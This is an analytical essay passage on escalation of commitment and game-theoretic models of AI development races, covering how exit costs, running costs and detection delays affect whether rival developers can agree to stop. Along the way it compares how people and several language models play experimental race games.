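Replacing the manager is therefore a weaker test than it looks. If the new manager cancels the project, the old one may have continued it to justify a past choice or protect a reputation. Even a new manager might have the bias, because people sometimes respond to sunk costs that somebody else incurred. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which people ate more of a bland cake because another person had put time and money into it.

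The best test is to vary past spending by chance. The theatre-discount experiment did this, and comparing two developers that bought identical chips at different prices, because one ordered a month before a price cut, would do roughly the same. If the developer that paid more is slower to leave the race, and the two are otherwise alike, neither reputation nor information explains the difference well. The lottery experiment by Ronayne and colleagues also helps rule out these explanations. Participants could see that the other ticket was better and had no owners to impress, yet nearly a quarter kept the worse one.

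Some people do show a real bias, but it may not be the main cause of escalation inside firms, where managers have careers to protect. Sleesman and colleagues found that conflicts of interest between managers and owners were also associated with escalation. Public evaluation had little effect, which weakens the view that people persist mainly to impress others.

### People and language models in race games

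Some recent experiments use games designed to resemble an AI race. In one, from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), two players develop AI over an unknown number of rounds, nine on average. In each round they choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and also pays more right away. The player ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, but may then suffer a setback that wipes out all their earnings. The risk of a setback rises with how often they chose Unsafe. For a player who chose it in every round, the risk is 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

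The paper compares language models with people who played the same game in an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. The table gives the average share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

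The people varied far more than any one model did. They responded mainly to the opponent's last move and took more risks when they were behind. Some models responded more to the stated risk or to the gap between the players. Pham and colleagues also warn that a model may make plausible choices without following the game. A small model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

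Players in this game cannot quit, they pay nothing to continue, and a setback leaves them with zero rather than a loss. The game can therefore show how competition affects caution, but not whether players would keep paying to race after their costs had exceeded the prize. A version with an entry fee, a charge for each round and an option to quit would come much closer to testing this.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested escalation more directly in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, running 6,500 trials in which language models were given a two-stage investment task like Staw's. Models that decided alone or advised someone else escalated very little. But when two models discussed the decision as equals, they escalated 99 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when one outranked the other. When the instructions added heavy personal and organisational pressure, models gave the failing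 division an average of 69 percent of the money, slightly more than Staw's students had.

Staw's experiment is famous, and models have almost certainly met descriptions of it in training. A model working alone may therefore answer sensibly only because it recognised the test. Recognition explains the results for pairs and for pressure less easily, and those results matter if developers use models to advise on their own spending. But models don't have careers, so the response of a model told that its career depends on a division probably reflects how people in such stories usually behave.

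### From students to boards and investors

A board has more at stake than a student, who loses nothing by misallocating an imaginary $20 million. It also has more advice and more time, and all three differences should reduce simple mistakes. But a board has reputations to protect and a history with the project, which should make escalation worse. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, so the field evidence is more useful here than another classroom experiment.

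Professional basketball provides some evidence of escalation. Teams in the National Basketball Association choose new players in a draft, and an early pick is a large investment. Staw and Hoang (1995) found that teams gave early picks more playing time and kept them longer, even after allowing for how well they played. Camerer and Weber (1999), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, used better controls for other explanations, such as what a team knew about a player when it drafted him, and found that the effect remained but was weaker. So experienced managers with a lot of money at stake can escalate their commitment, though by less than the 1995 study suggested.

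In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput found that Californian banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. The old managers may have been reluctant to admit their mistakes. But they may instead have been hiding the losses deliberately, and new managers also like to blame losses on their predecessors, so the finding is weak evidence of a bias.

A few experiments have also been run outside the classroom. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) worked in a functioning organisation and found that, under some conditions, escalation fell when different people made the first and later decisions. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester tested innovation managers and found that persisting with a bad project affected their next decision differently from abandoning a good one. An AI developer that once stopped too early and watched a rival succeed may therefore behave differently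 from one that once stopped too late.

New outside investors should be less prone to escalation than founders because they have no past spending to justify and can simply refuse to invest. Existing investors may have to mark down what they already own if they refuse to put in more. A race that depends on new money from the same backers is therefore more exposed to escalation than one that must keep attracting new investors.

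None of these experiments measures how much a bias would prolong an AI race, but the war of attrition model can indicate the scale. In the basic example, two unbiased developers race for five years on average. If they overspent by half, roughly as the penny auction bidders did, the average race would last seven and a half years. If they were unbiased but faced an exit cost of 50, then at the 5 percent discount rate used earlier, each developer's concession rate would fall to 5 percent a year and the average race would last ten years.

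## AI race models in which no one can leave

In the dollar auction and the war of attrition, a player can quit at any time. Most formal models of AI races leave out that option because they are about how safely or quickly developers work. This makes them less useful to a developer that is considering stopping. The relevant questions about each model are whether a player can leave, whether leaving costs anything, whether staying has a running cost, and whether past investment affects the next move.

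### Choosing how safely to race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting safety by 0.1 helps a team as much as being 0.1 more capable. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

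A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to corner-cutting.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team already wins with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

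se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity grows. The table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 2 and shows the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
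| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an extra reason to take risks. The effect of adding teams can also reverse, making the race safer, if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large enough. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

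No team can leave this race, and none pays anything to stay in it. If rivals couldn't see who was competing, adding a free exit would change nothing, because a team always does at least as well by staying and choosing full safety as it would by leaving.

A visible exit could matter, though. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and μ is 0.5. Both choose a safety level of 0.5, and each expects a payoff of 0.375. If one left publicly, the other would have no rival to beat and would choose full safety. The team that left would then get 0.5, which is more than it expects from racing, but the team that stayed would get 1. Each would therefore want the other to leave, and the game would start to look like a war of attrition.

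The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues introduced a race with repeated choices in *To regulate or not* (2019). The experiments with Safe and Unsafe moves described earlier use versions of it. In the original, a safe developer pays an extra cost every round. In the version from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two safe developers finish together and split the prize, while an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize.

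Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the prize is so large that other payoffs barely matter. Payoffs in the model are measured per round, so finishing sooner raises them. Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if the chance of a setback is below one third. But a developer with a safe rival gains by switching to Unsafe whenever that chance is below two thirds. Between one third and two thirds, both would do better if both were safe, but each has an incentive to choose Unsafe.

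*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) likewise finds that when the risk is low enough, unsafe development is better for both the developer and society. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) therefore warns that punishing all unsafe behaviour can suppress useful innovation, and reports that punishing only developers who have made a voluntary commitment avoids this. In these models, however, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed outsiders, unsafe development would be the better choice in far fewer races.

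Developers in these races can't leave either, but the past does matter to them because their progress and accumulated risk carry over. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, report the experiment with human players mentioned earlier. They expected the size of the risk and players' attitudes to risk to affect play, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and risk attitudes didn't predict unsafe play. The effect of the opponent's last move appeared only in later exploratory analyses, in which the player's own last move predicted little. The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analyses, the effect was only just significant when the researchers controlled for players' first moves, and not significant otherwise.

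### Slowing down or pausing

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, consider two countries instead of firms. Both are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each can develop it at a baseline pace, or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. If both do the same, each has an even chance of getting there first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, K. (The RAND report calls this c.)

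Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x whatever its rival does, which is worth (0.5 − x)v. If the rival is accelerating, both countries will suffer K anyway, so K drops out of the comparison and accelerating is better. If the rival is holding back, accelerating is what brings about the loss, so a country should accelerate only if

(0.5 − x)v > K.

With a prize of 100 and x at 30 percent, accelerating is worth 20. If K is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If K is 40, the game has two equilibria, like the earlier race with shared harm, and the countries need to trust each other enough to reach the better one.

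In a version of the model with multiple rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries collect returns until it does. If K is 10, a country that accelerates alone has a net gain of 10 when AGI arrives. With a 10 percent chance of arrival per round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns each country at least 1.1 more per round before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. With a 50 percent chance, it has to earn at least 10 more. Mutual restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

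Neither country can stop, however. One of them is certain to build AGI, and holding back only means building it more slowly. Returns before AGI arrives could be negative, which would amount to a running cost, but neither country could avoid it by quitting.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see the problem as one of trust. They argue that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it risks war with rivals, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. States that understood this would race only if they expected others to.

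*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to modelling exit. Two states each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing under a moratorium. A safe win is worth 1. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, and losing control lowers both states' payoffs by C. The paper bases the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers.

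For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give the following results:

- If C is below 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to.
- If C is above 8.9, a state pauses even if its rival races.

A moratorium can be in a state's own interest if losing control would be bad enough. Doubling the technological uncertainty in the model lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances. If one state's lead is so large that it would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

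The claim that a state may pause even if its rival races depends on what "pause" means. In this model, a paused state can still win, and any win is safe. Its chance of beating an equal rival that races is 18 percent. If pausing meant stopping entirely, the rival would be certain to win, and the 15 percent risk would be the same whether or not the first state had stopped. C would then drop out of the state's decision, and no disaster, however large, would give it reason to stop alone. The two states might still stop together, so the model supports an agreed moratorium better than a unilateral one.

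Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. But most of the government action they cite comes from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of what governments would accept in late 2026.

### Racing when winning has a negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The chance of catastrophe depends on the ratio of speed to safety at whichever firm reaches AGI first, according to *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (University of Illinois, 2026), an abstract for a seminar by Dziuda. A catastrophe hurts every firm.

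Dividing the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

In UChicago Harris (2026), a news article about the paper, Dziuda explains that firms would race on these terms because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose two firms are racing, a safe win is worth 100, a catastrophe costs each firm 400, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. The winner's expected payoff is 70 − 120, or −50, and the other firm's is −120. A firm with an even chance of winning therefore has an expected payoff of −85, which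 is 35 better than the −120 it would get by staying out.

This argument works if taking part costs less than 35 and the rival would be just as reckless without competition. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. Suppose one firm's exit would cut the risk from 30 to 20 percent. That firm's expected payoff from leaving would then be −80, so it would do better to leave even if racing were free.

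### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies similar reasoning to the moment when a player decides whether to deploy AGI. The first of two players to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, I is the investment the leader makes, and D is the loss that each player suffers in a disaster. S, which earlier stood for past spending, is here the follower's share of the value. The payoffs are

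leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player would rather lead than follow if L is greater than F. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when we set them equal. That leaves (1 − 2S)πV = I, which gives the preemption threshold

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π).

Deploying is worth it for its own sake only if L is above zero. This gives a second threshold, which Tan calls the survival threshold:

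V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the leader takes everything (S = 0), the investment is 10 and each player loses 100 in a disaster. Then V_P is 12.5 and V_S is 37.5.

| Value of AGI | Deploy first | Follow | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −22 | −20 | 0 |
| 20 | −14 | −20 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | −20 | 0 |

When AGI is worth 20, a player loses 14 on average by deploying, but 20 if its rival deploys instead. Tan calls the range between V_P and V_S the "suicide region", because players there rush to deploy something they expect to make them worse off. A bigger disaster widens the region. If D doubles to 200, V_S rises to 62.5 but V_P stays at 12.5. A planner who cared about both players would wait until AGI was worth 62.5 even if D were only 100, because the planner would count the loss twice.

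Tan describes I as a sunk cost, but in these formulas only the leader pays it, so a player can still avoid it by not deploying. Suppose instead, going beyond Tan's paper, that both players have already spent it. The follower has then lost the 10 as well, so I cancels just as D does. Under the forward-looking rule, we can set I to zero, and the thresholds fall to 0 and 25. A firm now prefers deploying to following at any positive AGI value. Even if AGI is worth only 5, the firm expects −16 from deploying and −20 from following.

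In the model, the investment is the only cost a player can avoid by following, so following saves nothing once both players have invested. In reality, a follower could still avoid some of the cost of deployment, so the preemption threshold would probably lie between 0 and 12.5.

### When the disaster term cancels

The expected loss from a disaster cancels only if the rival would deploy anyway, at the same risk. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as it can retaliate. Waiting is then worth about 0, so the expected loss from a disaster stays in the comparison. Using the numbers above, with π now the chance that a first strike succeeds, the threshold for striking is 37.5, the same as V_S.

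An AI developer is usually somewhere between these cases, because it doesn't know what its rival will do. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if this player doesn't, and suppose that otherwise neither deploys and both get 0. When the winner takes everything, deploying is better than waiting if

V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

This is Tan's preemption threshold when q is 1 and the survival threshold when q is 0. When AGI is worth 20, a player should deploy only if it thinks there is more than a 70 percent chance that its rival will deploy if it doesn't.

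This also weakens Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules. If the warning shot convinced players that D was 200 instead of 100, they would need to be 85 percent sure that the rival would deploy, instead of 70 percent. Only players who were already certain of this would be unaffected.

The risks also have to be equal. If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70 percent chance, letting the rival go first adds 10 to the expected loss, and V_P falls from 12.5 to 0. If it instead thinks the rival's AGI has a 90 percent chance, V_P rises to 25. Tan discusses the first case, which he calls the "saviour's trap", and cites several AI leaders who have justified racing on these grounds. The first belief is probably more common, since few developers enter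 a race thinking their rivals are more careful.

Timing can also make the risks unequal. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, though each year helps less than the last. If five years of work make AGI 80 percent safe, a sixth year makes it about 86 percent safe. If the rival couldn't deploy until that sixth year, following would be less dangerous than leading, and V_P would rise from 12.5 to about 19. The disaster terms therefore cancel exactly only if both players could deploy at the same time.

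Some dangers may fall mainly on the player that races. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a country close to superintelligence might face a preemptive attack on its data centres and chip factories. A country that stopped would avoid that attack, so the expected loss would not cancel out when the country compares racing with stopping.

In the RAND model, mutual restraint becomes stable if the shared loss, K, is large enough. Tan replies that this model describes a choice made before the race begins, and argues that once the race is under way, a player should take its rival's acceleration as the default. The two models differ on whether a player should assume that its rival will accelerate. If the rival does accelerate, K drops out of the RAND comparison too, so both models lead to the same choice.

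A rival's past racing isn't enough to show that it would keep racing if others stopped, because it may only have been responding to them. Tan also accepts that a player could return to the survival threshold if reliable monitoring showed that a rival couldn't deploy for a long time, although the same monitoring might set off a sprint near the end. Tan's reply therefore seems strongest for the last weeks before deployment, when a rival could act before anyone confirmed that it was holding back, and much weaker for the years of investment before then.

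### What leaving out exit costs does to the advice

In all of these models, a player can change course without penalty. Their results therefore suggest that players will hold back once they fear a disaster enough and can trust each other. That prediction can be too optimistic when there are exit costs.

In a version of the RAND example where the loser of the race gets nothing, the prize is 100, x is 30 percent and the shared loss is 40. If both countries hold back, each expects 50. A country that accelerates alone expects 30, so mutual restraint is stable. If both accelerate, each expects 10. Now suppose both are already accelerating and slowing down would reduce each country's payoff by X.

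| Cost of slowing down, X | Both slow down | One accelerates alone | Both accelerate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 10 | A joint slowdown is stable |
| 25 | 25 | 30 | 10 | Both want a joint slowdown, but each would break it |
| 45 | 5 | 30 | 10 | Neither wants even a joint slowdown |

With an X of 25, the countries are again in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both know that the disaster would outweigh the benefits of acceleration. Building trust would no longer be enough, because each country would gain by accelerating even if it were certain that the other would slow down. They would also need some penalty for breaking the agreement or a way to reduce X.

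Leaving out the running cost tends to cause the opposite error. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a weak team stays to the end because competing is free. If it had to pay to compete, it might leave, and the remaining teams would have less reason to cut safety. With an enmity of 1, μ = 2 and no information, going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 60 percent to zero. Such models may therefore exaggerate the danger of a crowded race whose weaker firms are running out of money.

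Leaving out the exit cost matters little if the players haven't yet signed contracts or made public promises. It also matters less for advice about how carefully developers should work, since a developer can add safety tests and keep its staff, chips and customers. If slowing down cost only 5 in the example above, mutual restraint would still be stable. The omission matters most for proposals to stop altogether, such as a moratorium, especially once developers have spent years building up commitments.

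Fudenberg and Koh do let a firm stop, which none of the models in the following table fully allows.

| Model | Can a player leave? | Cost of leaving | Running cost | Does past investment affect the next move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | No, it chooses a safety level | None | None | No |
| *To regulate or not* and later versions | No, it chooses Safe or Unsafe | None | Only the extra cost of Safe | Progress and risk carry over, but spending doesn't matter |
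| Abraham and colleagues | No, it can only slow down | None | Only if returns before AGI are negative | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | It can pause, but may still win | None | None | Only through a fixed lead in capability |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No, it divides resources between speed and safety | None | None | No |
| Tan | It can decline to deploy first | None | None, only a single investment | Time spent on safety research does, but money already spent doesn't |

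## AI race models in which a firm can stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms decides only when to stop. Until then, a firm's technology advances at a constant speed, so the time it has spent in the race also measures how advanced its technology is. A firm that stops keeps selling what it has already built, but it earns less as its rival pulls ahead. It can never improve its technology again, whereas a state that paused in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues could still win.

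While either firm is still developing, there is some chance per year, λ, of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This chance depends only on how advanced the leader is. Using technology that has already been developed carries no such risk, so the danger disappears once both firms stop developing.

### Where advancing no longer pays

Suppose a firm knows that its rival's technology will not change. Another month of development would raise all the firm's future profits by some percentage but also put them at risk. If the month adds 4 percent, the firm should continue when the chance of disaster is 3 percent and stop when it is 5 percent. The discount rate makes no difference, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of profits.

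Let π(x, y) be the yearly profit of a firm with technology x whose rival has technology y. (In Tan's model, π was the probability that AGI is safe.) For two firms that are level at time t, the gain no longer covers the risk when

∂ log π(x, y)/∂x ≤ λ(t), at x = y = t.

The left side of the inequality is the rate at which the firm's own progress raises its profit, and the threshold τ^R is the first time the inequality holds. A firm that used this rule while its rival was still racing would be too optimistic, because it would ignore the profit it would soon lose to the rival's progress. So τ^R is quite a late date to stop.

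If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither continues past τ^R in any equilibrium. A firm alone in the race at that point will stop, because the gains from its own progress no longer justify the risk. Its rival knows this, and so can end the race by stopping at τ^R. The rival prefers this to continuing, which would not be worth the risk even if the other firm stood still.

Even so, a disaster can be likely before τ^R. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 30 percent a year by making the product more valuable, and at another 50 percent a year by taking customers from a level rival. The risk of a disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent a year, so it takes about 3.5 years to reach 80 percent, the total gain from advancing. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this case, both firms continue until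 then, and the chance of a disaster by that point is 78 percent.

If the two firms decided together, they would not count customers taken from each other as a gain. They would stop when the danger reached 30 percent, after about one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. Perfect monitoring therefore gets both firms to stop, but much later than is best for them.

The leading firm always gets at least as far as it would have if its rival had never started, which is 1.9 years in this example. In some equilibria, one firm stops early and the other continues for a while, but both stop before τ^R. In the rest, both stop exactly at τ^R.

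### When a stop takes time to notice

Now suppose that news of a stop reaches the rival only after a random delay. The detection rate, ω, is the chance per year that the news arrives, so the average delay is 1/ω years. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with two firms that have already reached τ^R, using the following numbers (with the unit of time taken here to be a year):

- r = 0.1 is the discount rate.
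- λ = 1 is the danger while anyone is developing. It stays constant, and gives a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year.
- α = 0.5 is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. (In the dollar auction, α measured spite.)
- β = 0.25 is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers its profit.

Since λ is larger than α, a firm that learns its rival has stopped will stop immediately. The table gives the value of each course of play in years of current profit. A steady income of 1 a year is worth 1/r, or 10. Danger and lost business increase the denominator, and growth reduces it.

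| Course of play | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| The firm races for ever, and its rival has stopped | 1/(r + λ − α) | 1.67 |
| Both race for ever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and its rival never does | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first starts in the bottom row and moves to the top one if the news reaches its rival before a disaster. Allowing for discounting, danger and lost business during the wait, stopping first is worth

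0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35),

where 9.26 is the difference between 10 and 0.74, and 1.35 is r + λ + β. Racing for ever is worth 1.18. The two are equal when the fraction ω/(ω + 1.35) is 0.047, which gives a critical detection rate of 1/15. In general, the critical rate is

rα/(λ − α + β).

If ω is 1/15 or less, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, and disaster is certain to strike eventually. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, but neither firm would stop first. If ω is above 1/15, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless disaster strikes before they do.

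A detection rate of 1/15 means an average delay of 15 years, while a disaster is likely within a year or two. The news has only a one in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster, but that is enough because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as the race. The threshold is this low because the example assumes extreme danger. If λ were 0.6 instead of 1, the average delay could not exceed seven years.

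Fudenberg and Koh also state the condition r > α − β, which these numbers do not satisfy. This failure doesn't affect the values above, because a danger of 1 a year is enough to keep them finite.

Even with fast detection, each firm would rather stop second. If news of a stop takes a month on average to arrive, stopping first is worth 9.06 years' profit, while a firm whose rival has just stopped can expect 9.60 if it continues until it hears the news. The game is therefore a war of attrition in which outlasting the rival gains a firm about half a year's profit. But each month that both continue costs a firm about 0.6 years' profit, so it isn't worth holding out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under fairly general conditions, the expected overshoot past τ^R shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

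### When the rival may never stop

So far both firms have been certain that the other would follow. Suppose instead that each firm is willing to stop with probability p and otherwise never stops, like the obstinate types in the war of attrition. Willing firms might then cooperate in two ways, which require different amounts of trust.

One firm can stop first and hope to be followed. It does so if

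p × (value of stopping first) + (1 − p) × 0.74 ≥ 1.18.

Alternatively, the firms can agree on a date and both stop then, without waiting for proof. The temptation now is to keep racing on that date and stop only when news arrives that the rival really did. If the rival never stops, this caution saves the firm 0.44, the difference between 1.18 and 0.74. If the rival does stop, the cautious firm loses part of the 10 it would have had, because it keeps the danger alive until the news comes. This loss is

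(λ − α)/(r(ω + r + λ − α)), or 5/(ω + 0.6) with these numbers.

A firm keeps to the agreed date if p times that loss is at least (1 − p) times 0.44. The table shows the smallest p that makes each kind of cooperation possible.

| Average delay in detection | Trust needed to stop on an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
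| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5.2% |

With a two-year delay, the possible outcomes depend on the level of trust, p. If p is below 8.7 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms are willing to stop. Between 8.7 and 17 percent, two willing firms may either stop together at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, it is worth stopping first if the rival seems too likely to hold out, so two willing firms are less likely to race forever. The chance that they do is at most the square of the odds, p/(1 − p), at the 17 percent threshold, divided by the square of the odds at the actual p. If p is 50 percent, this limit is about 4 percent.

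Better monitoring moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. It helps a firm that stops first, because the rival follows sooner, but it also lowers the cost of ignoring an agreed date and waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. If the rival has stopped, waiting costs a firm 5.9 years' profit with a four-year detection delay, but only 3.1 with a one-year delay. The possible saving from waiting is 0.44 years' profit in both cases.

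Suppose two firms each believe there is an 8.3 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If each firm would take four years to learn that the other has stopped, they can both stop on an agreed date. If better monitoring cuts that delay below about 2.3 years, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement collapses and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about seven months, and then one firm has to stop first and the other follow.

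The guarantee restored at seven months is fairly weak, though. With a six-month delay, it ensures only that two willing firms race forever no more than 90 percent of the time. With a one-month delay, the limit is 38 percent. Firms that trust each other this little would have trouble under almost any monitoring system. If firms trust each other more, better monitoring could still undermine an agreed stopping date, but one of them would be willing to stop first.

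The trust thresholds and the critical detection rate are both low because racing is worth so little in this example that a firm should give it up for a small chance of a joint stop. With perfect monitoring, a firm would stop first if it thought its rival was at least 4.7 percent likely to follow. If λ were 0.6, that threshold would be 13 percent.

### Charging a firm for stopping

A firm in this model can stop without paying anything, and it saves nothing by stopping because development has no running cost. Neither assumption fits a developer with long contracts and large bills. The calculations in this part therefore add a cost of stopping and a running cost to Fudenberg and Koh's example.

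Suppose that a firm must pay a one-time exit cost equal to K years of its current profit when it stops, whether it stops first or second. A firm that races until disaster never pays it. (In the RAND model, K was a shared loss.) Both firms have the same K and know it, and both are certainly willing to stop if stopping leaves them better off. Everything else is as before.

Stopping first is now worth K less, so it beats racing only if

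0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35) − K > 1.18.

Solving for ω gives a critical detection rate of

1.35 × (K + 0.44)/(8.82 − K).

| Exit cost, K | Critical detection rate per year | Longest average delay at which a firm would stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 15 years |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 years |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 19 months |
| 5 | 1.9 | 6 months |
| 8 | 14 | 26 days |
| Above 8.33 | None | None |

At K = 5, a firm's exit cost is half its value after a joint stop, and the rival has to notice about 29 times as fast as when stopping is free. The firms could still stop on an agreed date, which would leave each with 5 instead of 1.18. But if monitoring is slower than the minimum speed in the table, racing forever is also an equilibrium, and neither firm can escape it by acting alone.

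The last row follows from the choice facing the firm that stops second. When it learns that its rival has stopped, it can also stop and get 10 − K, or race alone forever and get 1.67. Stopping is better only if K is below 8.33. Racing alone for a while and then stopping can't beat the better of these options, because its value always lies between them. If K is above 8.33, a firm that stops knows its rival will never follow, however quickly the rival notices, so neither firm stops first. This outcome, called blocked exit, occurs even though both firms know that the race will end in disaster.

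In the narrow range from 8.33 to 8.82, both firms would still be better off stopping together, but each would do even better by racing while the other stopped, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 8.82, each would rather race than stop, even if the other stopped at the same moment.

Exit costs also greatly increase the trust a firm needs before it will stop first. With perfect monitoring and K = 5, it would do so only if it thought its rival at least 59 percent likely to follow, compared with 4.7 percent when stopping is free. Even a rational firm behaves exactly like one that never stops if its exit cost is above 8.33. So a developer that can't see how expensive its rival's contracts are has good reason to doubt that the rival will follow, even if it believes the rival's chief executive wants to.

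A running cost, unlike an exit cost, makes stopping more attractive, because a firm that stops no longer pays it. If development uses up half of a firm's profit, racing for ever is worth 0.59 instead of 1.18. With no exit cost, any running cost above 37 percent of profit would make the firm stop even if its rival never noticed. But when the exit cost K is 5, a running cost of half of profit only lowers the critical detection rate from 1.9 to 1.5. In this example, a large exit cost matters much more than a large running cost, because a disaster will probably end the running payments early.

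These figures depend on the exit cost growing along with profit, as it might if it were mostly lost business or standing. A fixed sum, such as a contract penalty, would shrink relative to a growing profit, so it could only delay a stop. For example, if a firm's rival has stopped and the firm's own exit would cost a fixed sum equal to ten years of today's profit, the firm would race alone for about 19 months before stopping too. The chance of a disaster in that time is 79 percent.

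### Danger that outlasts the race

The baseline model is also generous in another respect, which is that a stop removes the danger completely. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if the danger stays for good at the highest level the race has reached. A firm can then avoid only the increase in danger, and the stopping rule becomes

∂ log π(x, y)/∂x ≤ λ′(t)/(r + λ(t)), at x = y = t,

where λ′ is the rate at which the danger is rising. A danger that is severe but constant no longer gives anyone a reason to stop. A higher level of danger can even prolong the race, because a firm that will probably be ruined anyway has less to protect.

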